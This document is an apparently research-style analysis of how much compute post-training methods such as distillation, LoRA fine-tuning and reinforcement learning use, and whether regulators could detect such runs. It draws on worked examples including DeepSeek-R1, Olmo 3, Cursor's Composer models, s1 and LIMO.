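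Thinking Machines Lab calculated how the computation divides between a 32-billion-weight teacher and an 8-billion-weight student. Training on 400,000 collected answers took 8.5 × 10^20 operations at the teacher and 3.8 × 10^20 at the student. The formula gives a less uneven split, but the teacher still does most of the work. On-policy distillation, starting from the student this produced, took 8.4 × 10^19 operations at the teacher and 8.2 × 10^19 at the student, close to the even split the formula gives. Sixteen H100s at 30 per cent utilisation could do the student's part in 22 hours for the first run and about 5 for the second, though generating text one token at a time would probably slow the second down.

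The two halves can happen in different places and months apart. A developer can buy answers from a company that serves the teacher to thousands of other customers, then train the student on a rented server. To the teacher's owner, the first half looks like a series of ordinary requests, which the owner may not recognise as distillation. Some developers can skip this half by using answers that have already been published. The 400,000 answers came from OpenThoughts-3, a public dataset that its makers had generated with another model.

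On-policy distillation ties the teacher's work more closely to the student's training, because the teacher has to score new text throughout the run. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, describes a version in which the teacher runs on its own inference server and returns probabilities to the training job. A host of both the server and the training job could look for steady traffic between them. Few outside customers could distill this way, since they would need a provider willing to return probabilities for text they supply.

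The split also makes it harder to count operations toward any limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count the forward passes that generated non-public training data, including discarded answers, but not the computing that trained the teacher. A developer that bought the answers often does not know how large the teacher is, so it can only guess how much computing generated them.

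### Disclosed jobs beside pretraining

The *Olmo 3* report is consistent with the 30 per cent utilisation assumed above. The Allen Institute pretrained a 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^24 operations for this run, which implies utilisation of 30 per cent.

The table uses that figure where developers published the tokens and chips but not the time. It uses an average power of 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and network equipment, and treats all chips as H100s.

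| Job | Operations | Chips | Duration | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 | 54 days | 2.6 MW | 3.4 GWh |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1.1 × 10^24 | 512, then 1,024 | 45 days | 0.7, then 1.3 MW | 1.3 GWh |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation | not published | 16 (assumed) | 4.7 days | 20 kW | 2.3 MWh |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 2.0 × 10^21 | 64 | 29 hours (calculated) | 82 kW | 2.4 MWh |
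| Olmo Hybrid 7B, fine-tuning on instructions | 1.4 × 10^20 | 64 | 2 hours (calculated) | 82 kW | 0.2 MWh |
| LoRA on preference pairs | under 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 | 33 hours | 1.3 kW | 42 kWh |
| LoRA on example answers | under 4 × 10^19 | 1 | 11 hours | 1.3 kW | 14 kWh |

The figures for Olmo Hybrid, a 2026 variant of Olmo 3, come from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). If the developers' token totals count only one of their two passes over the data, the operations, time and energy double. The two LoRA jobs come from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of how well models compare documents. It gives no operation counts, so the table shows the most operations one H100 could perform in the time each job took. A preference pair is a better and a worse answer to the same question.

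The largest fine-tuning job in the table used about a five-hundredth of the energy used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. It ran on 64 chips for little more than a day, while pretraining used up to 1,024 chips for a month and a half. Each single-chip job draws less power than an electric kettle.

But developers seldom run such a job only once. Post-training Olmo 3 32B took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation, partly because the team repeated each stage with different settings. Testing a range of settings for the preference stage took about 18 hours, on 64 chips per job. Someone watching the cluster would have seen a series of similar jobs, a more distinctive pattern than one short run, although ordinary research also produces it.

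A developer with access to many chips can also make a job very short. In MLPerf, an industry competition, companies time how fast their hardware trains a model to a fixed standard. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the tests, LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B on a set of government reports. In the June 2026 round, four Nvidia GB300 chips took 19 minutes and 512 of them took 24 seconds, according to Wccftech. Finishing faster by using more chips takes more energy. Firmus, a data-centre operator, estimated that the 2024 version of the test used 3.6 kilowatt-hours on 8 chips and 14 on 512. Either amount would be too small to notice in a large site's hourly electricity reading.

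### What outsiders can still see

None of the methods that find large data centres works for a run on 64 chips. Epoch AI tracks American sites of 100 megawatts or more, and 64 chips draw less than a thousandth of that. If the run takes place at a larger site, it changes nothing on the outside of the building.

The remaining evidence is mostly rental and sales records, and people who know about the run. Scher and colleagues would have governments make "reasonable efforts" to track sales above one H100-equivalent, but would not require registration of every chip. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission, discuss comparing different estimates of the same run, monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Only whistleblower protection is much help with an undeclared run on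 two servers, because there is no declared estimate to compare and no large cluster to monitor.

Finding such a run would not prove a violation either. MIRI's draft explicitly allows training below 10^22 operations without oversight or approval, and every fine-tuning job in the table with an available operation count falls below that threshold. The difficult cases are gray-zone runs, which stay below the limits written for pretraining but may still produce the abilities the rules were meant to prevent.

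### Ranking chips by what they can do

If the runs themselves are hard to see, a regulator might look at the hardware and ask which chips are capable of training at all. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a ranking of this kind to map where cloud companies offer AI computing. It puts each chip model in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Training | Fine-tuning | Inference | Examples |
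|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Nvidia H100 and A100, AWS Trainium |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | Nvidia A10, V100 and L4 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | Nvidia T4, AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | no | no | no | Nvidia Tesla P4 |

The OECD queries the public interfaces of seven cloud providers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, to find which chips they offer in each availability zone, the smallest location a customer can choose. It assigns each zone the tier of its best chip. The result shows which countries have the hardware to train models within their borders, but not how many chips a zone holds, so a zone with eight H100s and one with 80,000 both count as Tier 1.

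A more basic problem with using the ranking to detect post-training is that fine-tuning is possible in both of the top tiers, and a Tier 1 chip is equally suited to a permitted inference service and a forbidden run. Only the line between Tiers 2 and 3 separates fine-tuning from inference, and LoRA blurs it. Thinking Machines Lab finds that LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running the same model, so a chip that can serve a model comfortably can often fine-tune it too, unless its design rules out the backward pass. A chip's tier also depends on the size of the model. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can fine-tune Llama 2 7B with LoRA but cannot hold a 70-billion-weight model in the usual 16-bit format. The OECD's list places Google's TPU v3 in both of the top two tiers.

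## Reinforcement learning runs and their footprint

Fine-tuning needs a set of good answers before it starts, whereas reinforcement learning can start with only questions and a way to grade answers, because the model writes the answers during the run. The chips therefore spend much of their time generating text, as a chatbot's servers do, and the number of chips is a less reliable guide to how many operations the run performs.

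### The loop

The best-documented example is R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek started from the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 and first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a cycle with four stages:

1. Copies of the current model write answers. DeepSeek had them write 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, and collected 8,192 answers per cycle.
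2. A program scores the answers. For a mathematics question, it compares the final answer with the known one and awards 1 or 0. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests.
3. The trainer updates the weights. DeepSeek split the 8,192 answers into 16 batches and made one update with each.
4. The new weights replace the old ones in the copies that write answers, and the next cycle begins.

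The third stage uses the same forward and backward passes as fine-tuning, but the trainer multiplies each answer's effect by a number called its advantage. This number depends on how the answer did compared with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that question. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One caps how much an update can gain by shifting the probability of any single answer, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 updates.

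R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates over 198 hours. With 16 updates per cycle, it ran 650 cycles of about 18 minutes each. A cycle in a large pretraining run takes about a second.

### Why the chips run far below their peak

In a reinforcement learning run, generating answers usually takes more chip time than training on them, because chips generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. This is true even though generating a token takes only two operations per weight, while training on it takes six.

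During training the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. During generation the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one, leaving its arithmetic units idle while they wait. Generating many answers side by side lets them share each fetch, but DeepSeek's 8,192 answers came to only 16 per chip.

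Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent utilisation in reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining and fine-tuning. In the appendix to the same article, they give 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning and do not explain the difference. Both ranges are assumptions about the industry, not measurements of particular runs.

Suppose generation runs at 5 per cent of peak and training at 30 per cent. For each weight and token, generation needs 2 operations, which take 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time, and training needs 6, which take 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20. The chips spend two thirds of their time generating text, although generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. Their overall utilisation is 8 ÷ 60, or 13 per cent.

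Waiting lowers the figure further, because a cycle like DeepSeek's cannot move on to training until the longest answer is finished. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second per request. At that speed, it takes 11 minutes to generate an answer of 32,768 tokens, which was the maximum length until DeepSeek doubled it after update 8,200. If every cycle contained an answer of the maximum length, waiting for those answers would take about 143 of the 198 hours. The real wait was probably shorter, since DeepSeek used a faster decoding method to reduce it.

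Scoring also takes time. DeepSeek found that checking answers by rule, which includes running code, was slow, so it scheduled the checks to overlap with generation. Training a model to use tools also involves waiting for the tools to run.

An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates of a run can calculate only an upper limit on its operations. For pretraining, that limit is 3 to 7 times the number of operations the chips actually performed. For reinforcement learning, it is 5 to 20 times that number, using the higher of Denain and Wu's ranges.

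### Generators and trainers apart

DeepSeek's generators and trainers appear to have taken turns on the same chips, since the system cleared each model from memory before the next phase loaded its own. Other developers run the two jobs on separate chips. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, describes this setup. Composer 2 is a programming model built on Kimi K2.5, an openly published Chinese base model with 1.04 trillion weights.

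Cursor divided the work among four services: training, generation, the environments in which the model tries out its code, and evaluation. The run used AI chips in three regions. A partner company, Fireworks AI, handled generation on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each update, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each generation cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new weights.

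These transfers were a few gigabytes each, because each reinforcement learning update changes the weights very little and only the compressed difference was sent. A full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte even at 8 bits per weight. Only the chips inside the training cluster needed fast links to each other, which makes reinforcement learning a good candidate for spreading over many small sites.

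The generators also did not have to stay in sync with the trainer. They kept writing while it worked, and they could switch to newer weights in the middle of an answer. Cursor's team saw the training job continue through many partial or complete outages in the other services. The backward pass was not the bottleneck, so Cursor could run it in a slower, more precise number format.

The two halves of a reinforcement learning run can be separated, but they have to stay in regular contact. The update rule assumes that the answers came from something close to the current model, so answers that are too old lead to bad updates. Cursor's main strategy for keeping the run stable was to send out new weights quickly. Distillation doesn't have this limit, since a developer can use answers collected months earlier.

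No outside observer at a single site would have seen Cursor's whole run. A host of the generating clusters would see a large model producing text, as it does for paying customers, and a download of a few gigabytes after each update. A host of the training cluster would see training, but on only part of the run's chips. The environments leave a third footprint on ordinary processors, where Cursor's platform manages hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines per cluster. That platform also runs the agents Cursor sells, so from the outside these machines would look like normal business.

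### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's paper gave no training cost. DeepSeek published one in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
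| R1 | 512 H800s | 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some press reports give the number of chips as 648, probably because the multiplication sign was lost from the paper's "64*8", which is 512. The table confirms 512, because 101,000 chip-hours over 198 hours is 510 chips, and 648 chips would have used 128,000 chip-hours. Another common error is to give too short a time. A Reuters report on CTV News pairs the full $294,000 with 512 chips and only 80 hours, which would have cost $82,000.

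The two reinforcement learning stages took about 142,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the 2.66 million that DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model. The ratio is similar in dollars. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares the $294,000 training cost with roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

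Assuming the same average power as for the earlier runs, 1.28 kilowatts per chip, the cluster drew about 0.66 megawatts for under 12 days and used 182 megawatt-hours. That is a quarter of the pretraining run's power and about a twentieth of its energy. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find clusters twice this size.

### How many operations R1 took

The number of operations depends on how one counts. At the H800's peak FP16 speed:

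142,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 5 × 10^23 operations

At peak performance, the chips used for R1 could have performed five times as many operations as MIRI's limit on post-training allows. At the 5 to 20 per cent utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, they performed between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 operations, which is at or under the limit. Whether R1 exceeds the limit therefore depends on whether a rule counts peak or performed operations.

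DeepSeek's paper also allows a more direct estimate. Epoch AI had published a formula for the run in early 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed the cost:

operations = updates × answers per update × tokens per answer × active weights × 8

The eight operations are four for generation and four for the backward pass. Generation takes four instead of the usual two because DeepSeek-V3's method of comparing tokens with earlier ones requires a lot of arithmetic when the answers are long. Epoch AI did not know the number of answers per update, so it assumed 65,536, the number DeepSeek had used in earlier work, and warned that this was the largest source of uncertainty. It estimated 6.1 × 10^23 operations for R1-Zero and guessed that all of R1's training on top of the base model had cost about $1 million.

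The paper now gives 512 answers per update and 10,400 updates. With Epoch AI's reading of about 4,000 tokens per answer:

10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × 37 × 10^9 × 8 = 6.3 × 10^21 operations

This is about a hundredth of the earlier estimate, and it implies that R1-Zero's chips ran at less than 2 per cent of peak. Epoch AI had thought even 5 per cent utilisation was unrealistically low.

The new figure may be too low. The answers grew longer late in training, after DeepSeek raised the maximum length, so the average may have been well above 4,000 tokens. The average would have to be about 11,500 for utilisation to reach 5 per cent. The formula also leaves out the reference copy's forward pass and any second forward pass by the trainer, which together might add half as much again. Even so, the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges seems to fit R1-Zero better.

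An honest developer who counted tokens could have concluded that R1-Zero fell below MIRI's declaration threshold of 10^22 operations. An inspector who knew only the run's chips and dates would have estimated 3.6 × 10^23, well above the ban threshold.

The hardware limits would have been clearer, because DeepSeek used 32 times as many chips as MIRI's draft lets an owner keep unregistered. DeepSeek could not have shrunk the run to 16 H100s, which lack the memory to train a model of that size in full.

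But the developer has to do the reinforcement learning only once. DeepSeek used its models' answers to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples, totalling 4.3 billion tokens, and fine-tuned six smaller models on it for two or three passes. Fine-tuning the largest, which has 70 billion weights, takes 3.6 to 5.4 × 10^21 operations. Sixteen H100s at 30 per cent utilisation could finish in 9 to 13 days, and the run would stay below the declaration threshold, measured by operations performed.

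### The share at frontier developers

R1's reinforcement learning stage added little to the cost of pretraining, which was typical of the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending on this stage was "small for all players", according to the newsletter Signal to Noise. Epoch AI has put reinforcement learning at 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute for models of early 2025, and R1's 5 per cent of chip-hours is in the middle of that range.

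The share then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024 most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways to make much larger post-training runs worthwhile, and by one estimate post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, a share of 5 per cent would reach 100 per cent in a little over five months. Epoch AI noted that such growth could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the compute budget and could then grow further only if the total budget grew.

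OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch estimated that GPT-5's reinforcement learning used 10 to 200 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, so outsiders could not tell whether reinforcement learning was a modest addition or the larger part of the training.

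Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is right, a monitor that looked only for new pretraining runs would have missed all of these models.

Kourabi and Patel also describe large differences between companies in how much compute they use for post-training. They estimate that the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, were using about 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google probably used less than 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They think Google used more for Gemini 3, though still little compared with its rivals. These are analysts' estimates from the start of 2026, and the article does not show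 how they reached them.

### Composer passes its base model

The clearest disclosure so far comes from Cursor, which builds on models pretrained by other developers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If it used only slightly more, and reinforcement learning made up nearly all of the post-training, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used about 5 per cent as much compute as the pretraining. The increase took a few months.

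Nobody can convert this into a number of operations, because Cursor did not name the base model. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, a Cursor researcher avoided direct questions about the base model when Composer 1 came out. Cursor also does not define "compute". If it means chip-hours or money, post-training may still have used fewer operations than pretraining, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

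Cursor built its next model, Composer 2, by further pretraining Kimi K2.5 on text that was mostly code and then applying reinforcement learning. Cursor writes that 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on an open base model. If the other 15 per cent is the base model's own training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as the base model's makers did. It is unclear how much of Cursor's share was reinforcement learning and how much was further pretraining. MIRI's draft would count both as post-training.

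### From eight chips to thousands

Many reinforcement learning runs are still tiny. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the compute used by several runs that improved small models at mathematics. DeepScaleR took 3,800 A100-hours and cost about $4,500. STILL-3 took an estimated 1,200 A100-hours on eight chips, or about six days. Open-RS3 took 96 A40-hours, on a weaker chip than the A100. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, so DeepScaleR used at most 4.3 × 10^21 operations. None of these runs needs a declaration under MIRI's draft, however one counts them, and eight A100s amount to fewer than three H100-equivalents.

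A reinforcement learning run with as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take from 4.6 million chip-hours at 20 per cent utilisation to 18.5 million at 5 per cent, compared with 2.66 million for the pretraining.

| Run | Chip-hours | Operations performed | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 1,200 (A100) | 0.7 to 2.7 × 10^20 | no declaration |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 (A100) | 2.1 to 8.5 × 10^20 | no declaration |
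| DeepSeek-R1, both stages | 142,000 (H800) | 2.5 × 10^22 to 10^23 | declaration, at or under the ban |
| Reinforcement learning equal to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 4.6 to 18.5 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 times the post-training ban |

The table assumes 5 to 20 per cent utilisation throughout, and the last row is hypothetical.

Reinforcement learning by university groups is therefore as hard to find as fine-tuning, and a run like R1 is only somewhat easier. The runs for Cursor's recent models, and probably the largest runs at OpenAI, are comparable to pretraining runs in total chip time and energy, but the developer can split them across sites more easily. At the utilisation in the worked example, the hypothetical run would occupy about 5,400 chips for 54 days and draw seven megawatts. Only the 1,800 or so chips doing the training would need to sit together on fast links. The other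 3,600 would generate text and could be in another country.

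## How much capability a small post-training budget buys

Outsiders have little chance of noticing a small post-training run, and how much this matters depends on how far the run can improve the model. In early 2025, several research groups published experiments on this question, in which they trained publicly downloadable models further with a small amount of compute and tested the results.

Most of them used the same three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 69.7 per cent on it.

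### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights. They collected 59,029 questions and used one of Google's Gemini models to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They removed the questions that the Qwen model could already solve and drew 1,000 of the rest from across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning.

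Fine-tuning on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest number that MIRI's draft lets an owner keep unregistered. That is about seven chip-hours, which cost $14 at $2 each. Even at peak speed, the chips would have performed only 2.5 × 10^19 operations, 1/400 of the amount that MIRI's draft would require a developer to declare.

The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 problems to 15. The researchers then used a technique they call budget forcing while the model was answering. When the model produces a signal to stop reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues and often corrects a mistake. This raised the AIME score to 56.7 per cent with no further training. The score on MATH-500 rose from 84.0 to 93.0 per cent, and on GPQA Diamond from 49.0 to 59.6 per cent.

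The choice of examples mattered more than their number. A thousand examples drawn at random from the same pool gave 36.7 per cent on AIME, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7, no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3 per cent, against 50.0 for the selected thousand under the same conditions. With only 30 problems, the 3.3-point difference could easily be chance.

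Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025, *LIMO*) fine-tuned the same base model on 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions. They cut examples off at 16,384 tokens, so one pass over the data took at most 2.6 × 10^18 operations, and even a hundred passes would have been far below MIRI's declaration threshold. The model's score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent on AIME, from 79.4 to 94.8 per cent on MATH-500, and from 48.0 to 66.7 per cent on GPQA.

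The abstract of *LIMO* reports a larger gain on AIME, from 6.5 to 57.1, but 6.5 is the base model's score after fine-tuning on 100,000 problems from another dataset, which had made it worse. The fair starting point is the base model's original score of 16.5, which is ten points below what Muennighoff and colleagues measured for the same model. The two groups ran the test differently, with one taking a single fixed answer to each problem and the other averaging 16 varied attempts. Their scores for another model on GPQA also differ by more than ten points. The gain within each study is therefore more reliable than any comparison between them.

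Neither budget includes the work of finding the examples. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a model with 7 billion weights could solve in a few attempts. Assuming ten million problems, two attempts at each and 500 tokens per attempt, the filtering would have taken 1.4 × 10^20 operations, the same number as 50 passes over the final examples. Both groups also relied on reasoning written by stronger models. Both datasets are public, so a developer can download them without repeating any of this work.

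### Distilled models and reinforcement learning

The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, however, it scored 33.8 per cent, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 per cent.

*DeepSeek-R1* also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B without chat training. The table lists both runs with the experiments above.

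| Run on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model | Operations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, as tested for s1 | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, as tested for LIMO | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| s1, 1,000 examples, with budget forcing | under 2.5 × 10^19 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO, 817 examples | under 2.6 × 10^18 a pass | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| Distillation from R1, 800,000 examples | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
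| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 updates | about 5 × 10^21 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The operation count for distillation is calculated from the size of the dataset and the two or three passes DeepSeek made over it. The figure for reinforcement learning uses the same assumptions as the estimate for R1-Zero and could be off by a factor of several. On these estimates, distillation took less than half as many operations as reinforcement learning, and the distilled model scored 25 points higher on AIME. The distillation count excludes the teacher's training, which DeepSeek had already completed.

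Reinforcement learning on small base models gave mixed results. DeepSeek first tried it on a general model with 7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. A 7-billion-weight model already specialised in mathematics did improve, scoring 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version its makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

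These scores are now out of date. By January 2025, R1 had reached 97.3 per cent on MATH-500, so the test could barely distinguish strong models. Researchers still build on the small-budget method. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a successor, s1.1, which uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's and works with Qwen models of several sizes.

### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

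A gain of ten points on an exam is hard to compare with a limit on computing operations. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed converting such improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the post-training method.

The calculation needs to know how quickly the score rises with pretraining. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points, then:

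compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained ÷ points per tenfold increase)

The s1 model gained 10.6 points on GPQA Diamond. If ten times as much pretraining would have added 10 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^1.06, or about 11. For a base model pretrained with 10^24 operations, the same improvement would have taken roughly 10^25 more. The fine-tuning run took less than 1/400,000 of that.

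The rate of 10 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 20 points, the gain falls to a factor of 3.4. Measuring the true rate requires a family of models that differ only in their pretraining compute, which few developers publish. The result also varies from test to test. The s1 model gained 30 points on AIME, which the 10-point rate would convert into a thousandfold gain, a figure that reflects the formula more than the model. The measure also leaves out compute used after training. Part of the improvement came from longer answers, which take more compute each time someone uses the model.

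The gain also depends on the combination of method and base model. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, it reached only 10.0 per cent on AIME. So a regulator could not apply one fine-tuning factor to every model.

### New ability or old

The older Qwen model's result bears on a dispute about whether small post-training runs teach a model new abilities or bring out ones it already has. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already given the model the ability to reason, and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the same experiments, also describes the ability as latent in the pretrained weights.

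What a limit on post-training can achieve depends partly on whether small runs add capability or only bring out what pretraining put in. If they add nothing new, many published base models already contain the capability, and a cap of 10^23 operations on post-training will not stop small runs from bringing it out. Limiting pretraining would then be the stronger protection, because it would also limit what later small runs could reach. If post-training adds capability of its own, larger runs should add more, and the cap would limit how much.

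Several results suggest that small runs elicit ability the model already has. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the answers in the s1 dataset to be correct. Examples with so many wrong answers are a poor way to teach mathematics, but they can still show a model how to work through a problem at length. None of LIMO's 817 training problems were in Chinese, yet the model's score on China's postgraduate entrance exam rose from 48.2 to 73.4 per cent. The knowledge needed for that exam must have come from pretraining.

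The pattern across subjects supports the same conclusion. The next table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but did not go through R1's large reinforcement learning runs.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | Competitive programming | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 |
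| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in English | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA | Obscure facts, in Chinese | 68.0 | 63.7 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions on format | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The gains are largest on tasks where a long chain of reasoning helps and a program can check the answer. Recall of facts barely changed in English and fell slightly in Chinese. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that letting them reason for longer was not effective for tasks that depend on factual knowledge either.

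But elicitation cannot fully explain these scores, because sampling the models repeatedly before fine-tuning did not reproduce them. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen model 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, and it still scored lower than the fine-tuned version. The same method raised GPT-4o only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent on AIME 2024. The training at least taught these models to use long answers productively, by noticing errors and going back.

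Reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence of new capability, because the model receives no worked examples. During R1-Zero's training, accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The word "wait", a sign that the model was reconsidering, was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 updates. DeepSeek concedes that its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have been trained on this style of reasoning. As a check, DeepSeek also trained the specialised 7-billion-weight model, which came out a month before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model improved too, scoring 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's release, compared with 4.6 for the instruction-tuned version.

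The AIME 2025 results are also evidence that the models had not simply memorised the older exam. R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average, and V3 solved 3.3.

No student model overtook its teacher in these experiments. The 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 scored below R1 on all three tests, and s1 scored 56.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 60.0 per cent for the Gemini model that generated its examples. R1-Zero, which had no teacher, far outperformed V3. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

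The facts and techniques probably come mostly from pretraining, while the habit of long, self-correcting reasoning comes partly from post-training. A small run can copy that habit from a model that already has it. For a regulator, the origin of an ability matters less than whether people can use it, so an ability that no user could draw out of a model before a 26-minute run is, for most purposes, one that the run supplied.

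### Longer reasoning at use

If small runs mainly teach models to reason for longer, much of the cost comes later, each time somebody uses the model. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that longer reasoning accounts for most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning, and that scaling up reinforcement learning itself brings poor returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it.

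For the claim about longer reasoning, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on the hardest MATH problems. He estimated that only 6 of those points would remain if both models wrote answers of the same length, and attributed the other 28 to answers up to 30 times as long. He also attributed to length 15 of the 24 points gained on GPQA Diamond and 45 of the 49 gained on a mock AIME exam.

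The claim about poor returns rests on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in computing at use took the model from about 20 to 80 per cent on AIME. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning took it only from about 33 to 66. The second line is roughly half as steep, so matching the effect of 100 times more computing at use would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. (Using the approximate scores without rounding the slope gives a factor nearer 4,000.)

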